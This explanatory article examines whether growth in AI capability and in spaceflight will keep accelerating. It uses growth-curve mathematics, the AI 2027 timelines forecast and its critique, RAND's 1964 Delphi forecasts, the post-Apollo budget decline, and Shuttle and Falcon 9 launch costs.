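# Whether Progress in AI and Space Exploration Will Keep Accelerating, and What Past Rates Can Tell Us

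## What "accelerating progress" means

Accelerating progress is the idea that a technology or field of research improves faster over time. People have applied it to spaceflight, where the Apollo programme landed astronauts on the Moon less than twelve years after the first satellite. They now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where the length of task that the best systems can complete has doubled every few months in recent years. Forecasters often infer from such a record that the field will keep advancing at the same rate or speed up further. How well the record supports that forecast depends on what grew, why it grew, and what the forecaster means by "accelerating".

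### Three claims in one word

The weakest claim is that the absolute gains get larger each year. Exponential growth, in which the growth rate (the proportional change per unit of time) stays constant, is enough to make this true. A measure that starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year gains 10 in the first year, 11 in the second and 12.1 in the third. The gains can also get larger while the growth rate falls. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 rise by 3, 5 and 7, while their growth rate drops from 300% to 125% and then to 78%.

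A much stronger claim is that growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. To support this claim, a forecaster has to estimate an earlier and a later growth rate precisely enough to tell them apart. Splitting a short record in two leaves few data points for each estimate, so a recent speed-up is harder to establish than growth itself.

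People also call progress accelerating when milestones arrive closer together, but whether this means the growth rate has risen depends on how the milestones are spaced. Suppose a measure doubles every year and the milestones are 100, 200, 300 and 400. The measure takes twelve months to get from 100 to 200, seven more to reach 300 and five more to reach 400, even though its growth rate never changes. If the milestones are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead, each step takes 3.3 years, and the steps would get shorter only if growth were superexponential. Lists of historic firsts have no fixed spacing. Whoever compiles the list decides what counts, and if minor recent events come to mind more easily than minor old ones, the entries will cluster near the present regardless of how fast the technology advanced.

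### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A measure that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and one that grows by 41% a year doubles in two. A measure that doubles every seven months more than triples each year. Ten doublings multiply a value by 1,024.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary chart, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Superexponential growth curves upward.

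Exponential and superexponential curves are hard to tell apart on an ordinary scale. Both stay near the bottom for a long time and then shoot up, and the point where they appear to take off depends on the range of the chart. A measure that doubles yearly appears to take off around year seven on a ten-year chart and around year seventeen on a twenty-year chart. A steep curve on an ordinary scale is therefore evidence only of growing absolute gains. A logarithmic scale, however, makes large shortfalls look small. A measure that reaches only half its forecast value lies one doubling below the forecast line, which a reader could easily miss on a chart that spans twenty doublings.

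### Why a growth rate cannot rise forever

Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The fortieth doubling then takes about three and a half days. The total time for all the doublings is 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + ... months, a geometric series whose sum is 7/0.1, or 70 months. A constant doubling time of 7 months would produce ten doublings in that period. The accelerating curve requires infinitely many, so no physical quantity can follow it for the full 70 months.

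The 10% rule comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when AI systems would outperform the best human programmers at an AI company, as background research for a scenario called AI 2027. The forecast gave exponential growth in task length a probability of 45% to 50% and superexponential growth 40% to 45%. It modelled the superexponential case by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, as a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number. The starting task length doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity, so a system that could manage only a nanosecond of work would get there at the same time as one that could manage fifteen minutes.

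The critique concedes that such a curve may still work as a short-term approximation, and the model does switch to another method once task length passes a threshold. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts corrections, the largest of which would have moved the forecasters' median date back by about nine months. Their replacement model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), moved the median for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later, mainly because they changed how they modelled the automation of AI research.

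Some superexponential curves are gentler. If a growth rate rises by one percentage point every year, the measure never reaches infinity. But it outgrows every exponential curve, and even exponential growth eventually exhausts any finite supply.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot found that a superexponential curve fitted 24 estimates of world population covering 2,000 years. As IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* recounts, they reasoned that people cooperate and invent things that raise productivity, so a larger population makes further growth easier. Feedback of this kind pushes a growth rate up. Their curve reached infinity in November 2026, give or take five and a half years. It did well at first, and its forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s came closer than many demographic projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

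The growth rate, though, had peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the paper appeared, and fertility fell as contraception, women's education and city life spread. The population did not fall below the forecast until around 1993. For thirty years, comparing only the population total with the forecast would have revealed little wrong, even though the forecast depended on a rising growth rate and the rate was already falling. The United Nations now projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s.

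### Growth toward a ceiling

An epidemic spreads almost exponentially while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and slows as it runs out of people to infect. The usual model for growth of this kind is the logistic curve, also known as an S-curve or sigmoid, which starts out nearly exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling and then levels off. Its formula is

N = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

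where N is the measure at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate far below the ceiling, and t0 is the inflection point, the moment at which the curve, on an ordinary scale, stops steepening and starts to flatten. At that moment N is half of L. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) presents an equivalent formula as the general choice for growth in social and technical systems, with the caution that not every kind of interaction produces a logistic curve.

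On a logistic curve with ceiling L, the growth rate at level N is k(1 − N/L). This rate falls from the start. It is 99% of k at 1% of the ceiling, half of k at the halfway point, and a tenth of k at 90% of the ceiling. Absolute gains, however, keep rising until the inflection point at half the ceiling. A technology on the lower half of the curve therefore makes larger gains every year while its growth rate declines, so two people can agree on the data and still disagree about whether it is accelerating.

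Early data on a logistic curve would rarely reveal its ceiling. Long before the inflection point, the exponential term in the formula is so much larger than the 1 beside it that N is very nearly L·exp(k(t − t0)), which is plain exponential growth. Dividing the logistic curve by this early exponential gives exactly 1 − N/L, so the curve falls short of the exponential by the fraction N/L. A measure at 2% of its ceiling is 2% below the exponential, and few measures of technology are accurate enough to detect a gap that small.

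The table compares three measures. The first starts at 1% of its ceiling and would double every year if nothing held it back. The second has no ceiling, and the third has a ceiling ten times higher than the first's. All values are percentages of the lower ceiling.

| Years elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling at 100% | Ceiling at 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 60 |
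| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

The three values are within about 7% of one another after three years, but after ten the highest is eleven times the lowest. A forecaster at year three would need very precise data to choose between these futures, even though the forecast depends almost entirely on that choice.

Statisticians who have tried to estimate ceilings from early data report the same difficulty. In the blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) calls it naive to assume that early growth will stay exponential forever, even when no statistical test can tell the data from an exponential. He considers it slightly less naive, but still hopeless, to infer the ceiling from the early part of the curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports that observations from only the early and middle part of a logistic curve left an extremely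 wide confidence region (the range of values compatible with the data) for the ceiling.

These results also assume that the curve is logistic. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* drops that assumption and compares five curves that start with the same value and slope but differ in how they slow as the measure grows. Four level off, at ceilings from 0.5 to 2, and the fifth never does. With real data, a forecaster doesn't know the ceiling or the form of the slowdown.

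Assuming a ceiling and letting a computer estimate it introduces an error in the other direction. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make the bias worse. It recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay against predicting a plateau for every rising trend, gives an example from demography. In countries with falling birth rates, United Nations forecasters repeatedly projected that the decline would soon ease, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. The decline had to flatten eventually, but the forecasters could not tell from that when it would.

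### The argument from past rates

When someone forecasts continued growth from a past trend, the reasoning usually runs as follows:

1. The measure grew at rate r over some past period.
2. The causes of that growth will keep operating throughout the forecast period.
3. The measure will keep tracking the progress that people care about.
4. Therefore that progress will continue at rate r.

Past data can directly test only the claim about past growth. The claim that the causes will keep operating is the persistence assumption, and the claim about the measure is the measurement assumption. Both are about the future, so fitting the past data more closely does not establish either. A forecast of continued acceleration requires stronger claims than a forecast of continued growth, because the growth rate must have risen in the past and whatever raised it must keep raising it.

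Forecasters sometimes state their persistence assumption. Lifland and Jurkovic made their forecast conditional on no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant disruption of supply chains. Their forecast also suggests how much the measurement assumption can matter. Lifland judged that, to reach the forecast's milestone, an AI system would need to handle tasks of about six months if the tasks came from real work, but ten years if they came from an extended version of the available test suite.

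Testing the persistence assumption means looking at the money, labour, materials, energy and computing power used to make progress. A field may improve because it uses these inputs better or because it uses more of them. The chart of results looks the same in both cases, but the prospects for further progress differ. If a programme doubles its output by doubling its budget, and the budget already takes 1% of national income, seven more doublings would cost more than the entire national income. Astral Codex Ten likewise recommends understanding the process behind a trend wherever possible. For an epidemic, this means knowing how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people remain susceptible.

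Even if the argument fails, growth will not necessarily slow. The causes of growth can strengthen as well as weaken, and new ones can replace those that run out. A forecaster who rejects the persistence assumption has one less reason to expect rate r, but still needs a reason to expect any other rate.

Past data on other trends can provide indirect evidence about whether a trend will persist. A reference class is the set of past cases judged similar enough to the present one to forecast from, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. If 12 of 40 comparable trends kept their growth rate for a further ten years, the base rate of persistence over ten years is 30%. It is difficult to decide which trends are comparable. AI runs on computer chips, which suggests one class, but it also depends on very large investments by a few organisations, which suggests another, and the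 two may have quite different base rates. Forecasters who choose cases from memory will also leave out the many trends that faded with little notice, because people remember the ones that lasted for decades or ended abruptly.

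## Human spaceflight from Sputnik to the end of Apollo

Human spaceflight advanced very quickly for about a decade and then stalled. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, in 1957. American astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969, and many specialists expected people to reach Mars in the 1980s. But the last Apollo landing was in December 1972, and no one travelled beyond low Earth orbit again for more than fifty years.

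### The record as it looked in 1969

| Date | First | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 1957 | Satellite (Sputnik 1) | Soviet Union |
| 13 September 1959 | Spacecraft to hit the Moon (Luna 2) | Soviet Union |
| 12 April 1961 | Person in orbit (Yuri Gagarin) | Soviet Union |
| 18 March 1965 | Spacewalk (Alexei Leonov) | Soviet Union |
| 16 March 1966 | Docking in orbit (Gemini 8) | United States |
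| 24 December 1968 | Crew in lunar orbit (Apollo 8) | United States |
| 20 July 1969 | Crew on the Moon (Apollo 11) | United States |
| 7 June 1971 | Crew aboard a space station (Salyut 1) | Soviet Union |

The first person reached orbit three and a half years after the first satellite, and the first Moon landing came only seven months after a crew first orbited the Moon. Such firsts are not evenly sized steps, so a measured quantity is a better guide to the growth rate, and in 1969 the most obvious one was distance. Gagarin reached an altitude of 327 km in 1961 and Apollo 8 travelled about 377,000 km from Earth in 1968, an average of one doubling every nine months. Eight of those ten doublings came in a single step, when Apollo 8 left Earth orbit. Extending the average rate would have wrongly predicted that a crew would travel 55 million km, the distance to Mars at its closest, in 1974.

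The length of the longest flight grew even faster at first. Gagarin's flight lasted 108 minutes, and in December 1965 the crew of Gemini 7 stayed up for nearly 14 days, so the record had doubled about every seven and a half months. It then stood until June 1970, when two Soviet cosmonauts flew for almost 18 days. A return trip to Mars would take well over a year, so the length of flights mattered at least as much as distance for getting there. When Apollo 11 landed, the record for length had not grown in more than three years.

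### What RAND's experts expected in 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is a detailed record of expert forecasts, collected from 82 people on six panels, one of them on space. The study came from the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked closely with the US Air Force. About half of the participants were RAND staff or consultants, and the others included the writers Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov. The study used the Delphi method, which *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces to experiments on group prediction at RAND in the early 1950s.

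Delphi replaces a meeting with a series of anonymous questionnaires, so that respondents don't defer to a senior colleague or a persuasive speaker. In the first round, panel members suggested possible developments. In the second, they estimated when each would happen. In the third, Gordon and Helmer told them where most of the panel agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the final round, they passed on some of those reasons and asked for new dates. The rounds were about two months apart, and the space panel returned 18, 10, 15 and 18 questionnaires in the four rounds, respectively.

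For each event, the study reports the median year by which respondents gave it an even chance of happening, and the range containing the middle half of their answers. On the space panel, this range typically shrank to 63% of its original width when a question was repeated. That shows growing agreement, which may have little to do with accuracy. Panel membership also changed between rounds, and Gordon and Helmer reworded some questions. On the science panel, the median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer had told that panel that the pace of innovation was steadily increasing, a premise they could have asked its members to examine.

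Gordon and Helmer found the ranges "remarkably narrow" for space events expected within 15 years, and attributed this to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. The table below compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Where the study's text gives no exact date, the table uses the study's descriptions of 1984 and 2000 or the order of events on the study's chart.

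| Event | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 (range 1967–1970) | 1969 |
| Crewed Moon landing | Between 1968 and 1970 | 1969 |
| Crew inspecting satellites in orbit | 1970 (range 1970–1974) | First satellite captured by a crew in 1984 |
| Permanent lunar base | By 1984 | Not yet |
| Crewed fly-bys of Mars and Venus | By 1984 | Not yet |
| Robotic probe leaving the solar system | By 1990 | Pioneer 10 passed Neptune's orbit in 1983 |
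| Propellant made on the Moon | 1990 (range 1980–2020) | Not yet |
| People on Mars | By 2000 | Not yet |

The near-term forecasts did much better, but they were also easier to make. Congress was already paying for the Moon landing, so the panel mainly had to judge whether NASA would keep to its schedule. Neither a lunar base nor a flight to Mars had comparable backing, so the panel also had to predict what future governments would want. Gordon and Helmer recognised this problem with weapons, and asked for one set of dates under existing policy and another under a crash programme. The crash programme at least halved the expected wait for more than half the weapons. The published space forecasts have only one set of dates.

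The panels expressed more uncertainty about distant events. On average, the range spanned about as many years as the event was away, so an event expected in 2000 would have a range of roughly 1988 to 2024. These ranges show how much respondents disagreed and have no fixed probability of containing the event. Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which respondents were 90% confident the event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds year. The chart places a Mars landing no later than 1990, so if the typical ratio held for Mars, the panel was about 90% confident of a landing by 2011.

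Some panel members had identified the main obstacle, the cost of transporting machinery, and thought that making propellant on the Moon would take at least another fifty years, if it ever happened. Others expected no permanent base on Mars for fifty years because the logistics would be extremely difficult. The summary of the world in 2000 followed the majority view and described people on Mars and propellant production under way on the Moon.

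Outside space, the experts were sometimes too cautious and sometimes too bold. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short retrospective for RAND, notes that they expected the world's population to reach 8 billion by 2100, about eighty years later than it did. They forecast 4.3 billion for 1984, when the true figure was about 4.8 billion. Continuing the 1963 growth rate would have given a closer estimate of about 5 billion. For 2000, both methods were off by about a billion, with the experts too low and the extrapolation too high.

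### The plans of 1969

On 4 August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan to send people to Mars to a committee advising President Richard Nixon on the future of the space programme. Von Braun directed the NASA centre that had developed the Saturn V, the rocket that sent Apollo to the Moon. Under his plan, two nuclear-powered ships carrying six people each would leave Earth orbit in November 1981, reach Mars in August 1982 and return a year later, completing a 640-day trip. He argued that the challenge was no greater than the one the country had accepted in 1961, when President John F. Kennedy committed it to a Moon landing.

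In September, the Space Task Group concluded in *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) that NASA had the organisation and technology base to land people on Mars within 15 years. This was a claim about what NASA could do if the government chose to pay for it. The group recommended a looser long-range goal of landing before the end of the century, without setting a date. It also listed work that had to come first, including studying how people would cope with flights of 500 to 600 days and developing life support, power and propulsion reliable enough for the trip.

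NASA was then spending about $4 billion a year. The group considered five programmes:

| Programme | Annual cost | Crewed flight to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | Far above expected funding | As early as technology allowed |
| Option I | Rising to $8–10 billion in 1980 | Mid-1980s |
| Option II | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | 1986 |
| Option III | As Option II until the Mars decision | Date left open |
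| Lower bound | Falling to $2–3 billion | None |

The group rejected the upper bound as unaffordable. At the lower bound, NASA would stop flying astronauts once it had completed Apollo and its follow-on missions, and would expand its robotic programme. The group believed that budget could not sustain a continuing human spaceflight programme, because factories, test facilities and trained staff cost a great deal even when flights are rare.

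### Money and workforce

By the time von Braun made his proposal, NASA's budget had been falling for three years. In the table below, fiscal years run from July of the previous calendar year to June, and the amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending ($ billion) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.3 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3% |
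| 1964 | 4.2 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 5.4 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 1.9% |
| 1971 | 3.4 | 1.6% |
| 1972 | 3.4 | 1.5% |
| 1973 | 3.3 | 1.3% |

Between 1961 and 1966, NASA's spending doubled every 20 months. At that rate, if total federal spending had stayed the same, NASA would have consumed the entire federal budget within seven and a half years. Instead, its budget shrank, and its workforce, including contractors, shrank even faster. According to the Space Task Group, the workforce fell from a peak of 420,000 to about 190,000 by 1969.

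Some decline in spending was natural, because NASA had to build factories, test stands and launch pads before it could fly to the Moon, and it didn't need to build them twice. Because results lagged behind spending, flights kept improving long after the budget had peaked. The crew of Apollo 11 spent two and a half hours outside their lander in 1969, while the crew of Apollo 17 spent 22 hours outside theirs in 1972. Someone who followed only the missions would have seen rapid progress up to the last landing.

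At 1969 prices, NASA's spending peaked at about $6.7 billion a year. Option II, which planned a Mars flight for 1986, would have needed somewhat more than that in the early 1980s. With the budget falling, the plan depended on a later government restoring funding to roughly the Apollo peak and keeping it there for several years, though not on the budget resuming its earlier growth.

### Nixon's decision

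The Bureau of the Budget, which prepared the president's spending plans, opposed the committee's proposals. In September 1969 its director, Robert Mayo, advised Nixon to weigh space against everything else in the fiscal 1971 budget before announcing a decision. The government was fighting inflation and a war in Vietnam. The bureau's staff also questioned the value of human spaceflight because they thought any crewed project would return less for its cost than robotic ones.

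NASA asked for about $4.5 billion for fiscal 1971, and Nixon proposed $3.3 billion in his budget. In March 1970, he said that space would have to compete with other national priorities and that the country should stop treating it as a series of crash programmes. He still described sending people to Mars as a goal, but set no date. In January 1972 he approved the Space Shuttle, a reusable vehicle for reaching Earth orbit, but not the space station and Mars ships it was supposed to serve.

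NASA had already begun to cut its lunar programme. It cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970 so that it could use the rocket to launch Skylab, its first space station. In September it cancelled two more landings, which saved only about $40 million in that year's budget. After an explosion nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13 in April, some managers also wanted to stop before anyone died on a mission. In 1971 the White House considered cancelling Apollo 16 and 17 as well, but Nixon kept them.

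By fiscal 1974 NASA was spending roughly $2.5 billion a year at 1969 prices, within the range at which the Space Task Group had expected human flight to pause. No American flew in space after July 1975 until 1981, though robotic probes landed on Mars and flew past Jupiter and Saturn in the meantime. Of the group's programmes, the lower bound was closest to what happened over the next decade, although Nixon never formally chose it.

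### Did the political goal run out, or was Mars too hard?

A common explanation for the slowdown is that the United States had gone to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union and stopped paying once it had won. The record supports this well. In April 1961 Kennedy asked whether there was any space project with dramatic results that the country could win. At a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that he was "not that interested in space" and that the race with the Soviets justified the cost. In 1969 the Space Task Group acknowledged that the United States had won for the time being. It noted that public frustration over Soviet successes, which had helped build support for the landing in 1961, was gone. The Soviet Union's own Moon rocket failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972, so no new threat revived the race.

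The rival explanation, for which there is also good evidence, is that going to Mars was much harder than the planners had assumed. When von Braun presented his plan for a flight of 640 days, no one had spent more than 14 days in space. The longest single flight so far, by the Russian cosmonaut Valeri Polyakov in 1994 and 1995, lasted 437 days, and it stayed in low orbit, from which a crew can return to Earth within hours. Landing on Mars has also proved difficult, because the atmosphere is thick enough to heat an arriving spacecraft but too thin to slow a heavy one enough. Von Braun's lander would have weighed about 40 tonnes, while the heaviest vehicles to land safely since then have weighed about one tonne. Even the easier parts of the 1969 plan ran late. Under Options II and III, the shuttle and a space station would have been available in 1977, but the Shuttle first flew in 1981.

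The timing suggests that politics, rather than technical difficulty, stopped the Mars programme. If the technology had been the obstacle, NASA would have started building the hardware and then run into failures, delays or rising costs, but it never began developing a lander. The nuclear engine was further along. Engineers started a test version 28 times in 1969, yet the government ended the project in January 1973. The cuts also affected Moon landings, which NASA had already shown it could do, and it had the Saturn V rockets for the last two that were cancelled.

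Technical difficulty still mattered, because it was part of the reason a Mars mission would have cost so much. A mission that cost no more than another Apollo flight might have survived the budget review. Even if Nixon had approved the plan, von Braun's date would have been doubtful, since one serious problem with life support, radiation or landing could have delayed the flight by years. The programme stopped when it did because it lacked political support, and the cost and difficulty help to explain why no later president revived it on the scale of Apollo.

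### What forecasters could have foreseen

In 1966 a forecaster could have known that NASA's spending would not keep doubling every 20 months. It had reached 4.4% of the federal budget, President Lyndon Johnson had just requested less for the coming year than Congress had provided for the current one, and no large programme had approval to follow Apollo. But the forecaster could not have known from this that spending would fall by more than 40% in five years, because the government could have held it steady and moved the staff and factories on to a new project.

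The evidence of a coming slowdown was stronger by the summer of 1969. In 1967, after NASA's Houston centre asked companies to study crewed flights past Mars and Venus, Congress refused to fund such planning and cut the money for a robotic mission to Mars. In August 1968 Webb limited production of the Saturn V to the 15 rockets already on order. The workforce had fallen by more than half from its peak before Apollo 11 landed. A forecaster who knew this had good reason to expect fewer flights in the 1970s and to think a Mars landing in 1982 unlikely, even though the missions were at their most impressive.

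The length of the pause was much harder to predict. In 1969 the Soviet Union was still trying to reach the Moon, and a Soviet success might have restarted the competition. The Space Task Group saw cheaper launches as the way to reduce opposition to human spaceflight, but no one could have known how long it would take to achieve them.

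## Launch costs and launch rates from the Space Shuttle to today

Launches to orbit became much cheaper, but about thirty years later than NASA had planned, and on rockets built by SpaceX, a private company, instead of on the Space Shuttle. The number of launches per year nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025. Most of the additional launches were SpaceX flights carrying the company's own communications satellites. Exploration sped up much less over the same period, if at all.

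### What NASA expected of the Shuttle

The Shuttle's winged orbiter took off with two boosters and a large external tank, and glided back to a runway. In March 1972 NASA published a plan for 581 flights between 1979 and 1990, or about 48 a year. NASA estimated that a fully loaded launch would cost $160 per pound (about $350 per kilogram), compared with $900 to $5,600 per pound for existing rockets. The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes a more ambitious 1970 proposal from Max Hunter, of the aerospace company Lockheed, for 95 flights a year at $7 per pound.

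Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) pointed out in *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) that NASA's figure left out the $8.1 billion needed to develop and buy the Shuttle. It also assumed full loads, although the planned payloads averaged only 12% of capacity. With both corrections, the Shuttle would cost $3,500 per pound, compared with $3,100 for existing rockets. GAO also warned that the number of flights might be more uncertain than the cost of the hardware. In April 1973, NASA raised its planned number of flights to 779, and its new estimates tripled the expected savings.

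The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and never more than nine times in a year. NASA had assumed it would lose at most one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights, but it lost two in the first 113. Each accident grounded the fleet for more than two years. According to Pielke (2011), the programme had cost $192 billion by 2010, in 2010 dollars, or about $1.5 billion per flight.

In an interview with Michigan Public (2011), Pielke, a science-policy researcher, compared that figure with the $15 million per flight that NASA had promised in the early 1970s. The two figures differ by a factor of about 100, but they measure different things. The $15 million was the marginal cost, or the cost of adding one more flight, in the prices of the time. GAO's *The Content and Uses of Shuttle Cost Estimates* (1993) gives NASA's later estimate that cancelling one flight would save $44.4 million. Adjusted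 for inflation, $15 million in 1971 was worth about $53 million in 1993. If both estimates define marginal cost the same way, NASA's forecast of it was roughly right.

The forecast overestimated the number of flights. NASA had to pay for its workforce and facilities however rarely the Shuttle flew, so the average flight in 1993 cost $413.5 million, even without development costs. Assuming eight flights that year, those fixed costs came to about $3 billion. Spreading them over 48 flights would have reduced the average cost per flight to about $106 million, though that many flights would also have required more staff and facilities.

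Even Pielke, a critic with ten years of data, overestimated how often the Shuttle would fly. In 1992 he and his colleague Radford Byerly projected eight flights a year for 1991 to 2010, but NASA averaged 4.7.

### The price of a kilogram in orbit

*The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, compares dozens of rockets by dividing each one's launch cost by the most it can carry to low Earth orbit. The table gives some of the paper's figures, in 2018 dollars.

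| Vehicle | First launch | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard (US) | 1957 | 894,700 |
| Proton (Soviet Union) | 1965 | 4,100 |
| Saturn V (US) | 1967 | 5,200 |
| Space Shuttle (US) | 1981 | 61,700 |
| Ariane 5G (Europe) | 1996 | 13,100 |
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | 2010 | 2,700 |
| Falcon Heavy (SpaceX) | 2018 | 1,400 |

Launch costs fell steeply in the first decade of spaceflight, then showed little trend from 1970 to 2000, when new rockets averaged $18,500 per kilogram. They dropped again with Falcon 9. Forecasts that extended the 1960s trend would have been wrong for about forty years, and extending the flat period would have missed the drop that came with Falcon 9.

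The size of the recent drop depends on the comparison. Falcon 9 is 23 times cheaper than the Shuttle and seven times cheaper than the 1970–2000 average, but only 1.5 times cheaper than Proton, whose price Jones suspects the government subsidised. The Shuttle comparison also mixes cost with price, because Jones used the Shuttle's full programme cost, including development, but SpaceX's advertised price for Falcon 9.

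The advertised price needs a further correction because Falcon 9 can lift 22,800 kg only if SpaceX doesn't recover the booster, while the list price is for a flight that recovers it and carries about 17,500 kg. The blog Live in the Future gives the 2026 list price as $74 million, which works out to about $4,200 per kilogram. For missions to the International Space Station, which need a capsule as well as a rocket, Jones found that SpaceX had reduced the cost by a factor of about four.

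SpaceX doesn't publish its cost per launch. The consultancy Analysys Mason's *SpaceX IPO* concludes that the prospectus the company filed in May 2026 to sell shares to the public leaves key questions about its cost structure unresolved. Most of SpaceX's flights in 2025 carried its own satellites and brought in no launch revenue, so dividing its space segment's $4.1 billion in revenue that year by all its launches gives a misleading figure of about $25 million each. SpaceX adds the cost of the flights carrying its own satellites to the value of those satellites and writes it off over several years.

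According to the blog Charting the Rubicon, the prospectus cites NASA data for two figures per kilogram, an earlier average of $18,500 and $2,700 for Falcon 9. These match Jones's figures, and he took the Falcon price from SpaceX's website, so they are not independent evidence of what SpaceX spends.

### How reusing a booster saves money

Falcon 9 has a booster with nine engines and a smaller upper stage with one. A reusable flight works as follows:

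1. The booster burns for about two and a half minutes and separates, keeping some propellant in reserve.
2. The upper stage carries the payload to orbit, and SpaceX does not recover it.
3. The booster turns round, slows itself with its engines and lands on a ship or near the launch site.
4. SpaceX inspects and refurbishes the booster, adds a new upper stage and launches it again.

SpaceX therefore spreads each booster's construction cost over several flights, but it has to pay for refurbishment, and the reserved propellant reduces the payload. SpaceX keeps its real costs secret, so the table below uses invented round numbers: $30 million to build a booster, $5 million to refurbish it between flights, and $20 million per flight for everything else.

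| Flights per booster | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no recovery) | $50 million | $2,190 |
| 2 | $37.5 million | $2,140 |
| 10 | $27.5 million | $1,570 |
| 30 | $25.8 million | $1,480 |

With these numbers, flying a booster twice saves almost nothing per kilogram, because recovering the booster reduces the payload by about a quarter. Most of the savings come by the tenth flight, after which the upper stage and other expenses make up most of the cost. Reducing the cost much further would require recovering the upper stage too.

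The Shuttle was reusable but still expensive to launch because refurbishment cost so much. Launch operations alone needed about 11,000 people, according to Jones. SpaceX has done far better with reuse. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Was Over Half Of All Orbital Rocket Launches Worldwide In 2025* reports that SpaceX recovered boosters 162 times in 2025, and that one booster had flown 32 times.

Jones attributed SpaceX's low prices mainly to a simple design and to making most parts in-house. Reuse does not explain the original fall in price, because SpaceX had reflown only a few boosters when he wrote. Between 2018 and 2026 the list price rose from $62 million to $74 million, somewhat less than inflation. SpaceX has therefore passed little of any saving from reuse on to customers who pay the list price, and has used its cheap launches to build a business of its own.

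### Launch counts and Starlink

Countries made three attempts to reach orbit in 1957 and about 140 in 1967, a total that no year exceeded until 2021. The number stayed above 100 through the 1980s, partly because Soviet spy satellites worked for only a few weeks and had to be replaced constantly. As satellites lasted longer and the Soviet Union collapsed, launches fell to about 55 a year in the mid-2000s. Some of that decline came from better technology, so launch counts can be a poor guide to progress.

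The next table separates SpaceX's launches from those of the rest of the world. The SpaceX figures come from SlashGear's *How Many Rockets Did SpaceX Launch In 2025?*, and the totals from 2023 onwards come from Spider's Web's *Loty na orbitę to już codzienność, padł kolejny rekord* (2026).

| Year | World | SpaceX | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 114 | 25 | 89 |
| 2021 | 146 | 31 | 115 |
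| 2022 | 186 | 61 | 125 |
| 2023 | 221 | 96 | 125 |
| 2024 | 259 | 134 | 125 |
| 2025 | 324 | 165 | 159 |

Counts differ slightly between sources. Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* lists 329 attempts for 2025, apparently because it includes five tests of Starship, SpaceX's new rocket. On any count, SpaceX accounted for about two thirds of the growth in launches since 2020, and for all of it between 2022 and 2024. Launches by the rest of the world began rising again in 2025, mainly because China launched more.

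SpaceX created most of the demand for its launches with Starlink, its network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access. Of its 165 launches in 2025, 122 were for Starlink, according to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026). Without those 122 launches, the world total would have been about 200, still well above the peak of the 1960s.

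Starlink's finances also make the growth in launches more durable than Apollo's, which depended on Congress. *Surprises in SpaceX IPO Prospectus* (Forrester, 2026) reports that the connectivity business, mainly Starlink, earned $4.4 billion in operating income on $11.4 billion of revenue in 2025. The satellites last about five years, so SpaceX must keep replacing them. But once the network reaches its intended size, replacement alone cannot increase the launch rate.

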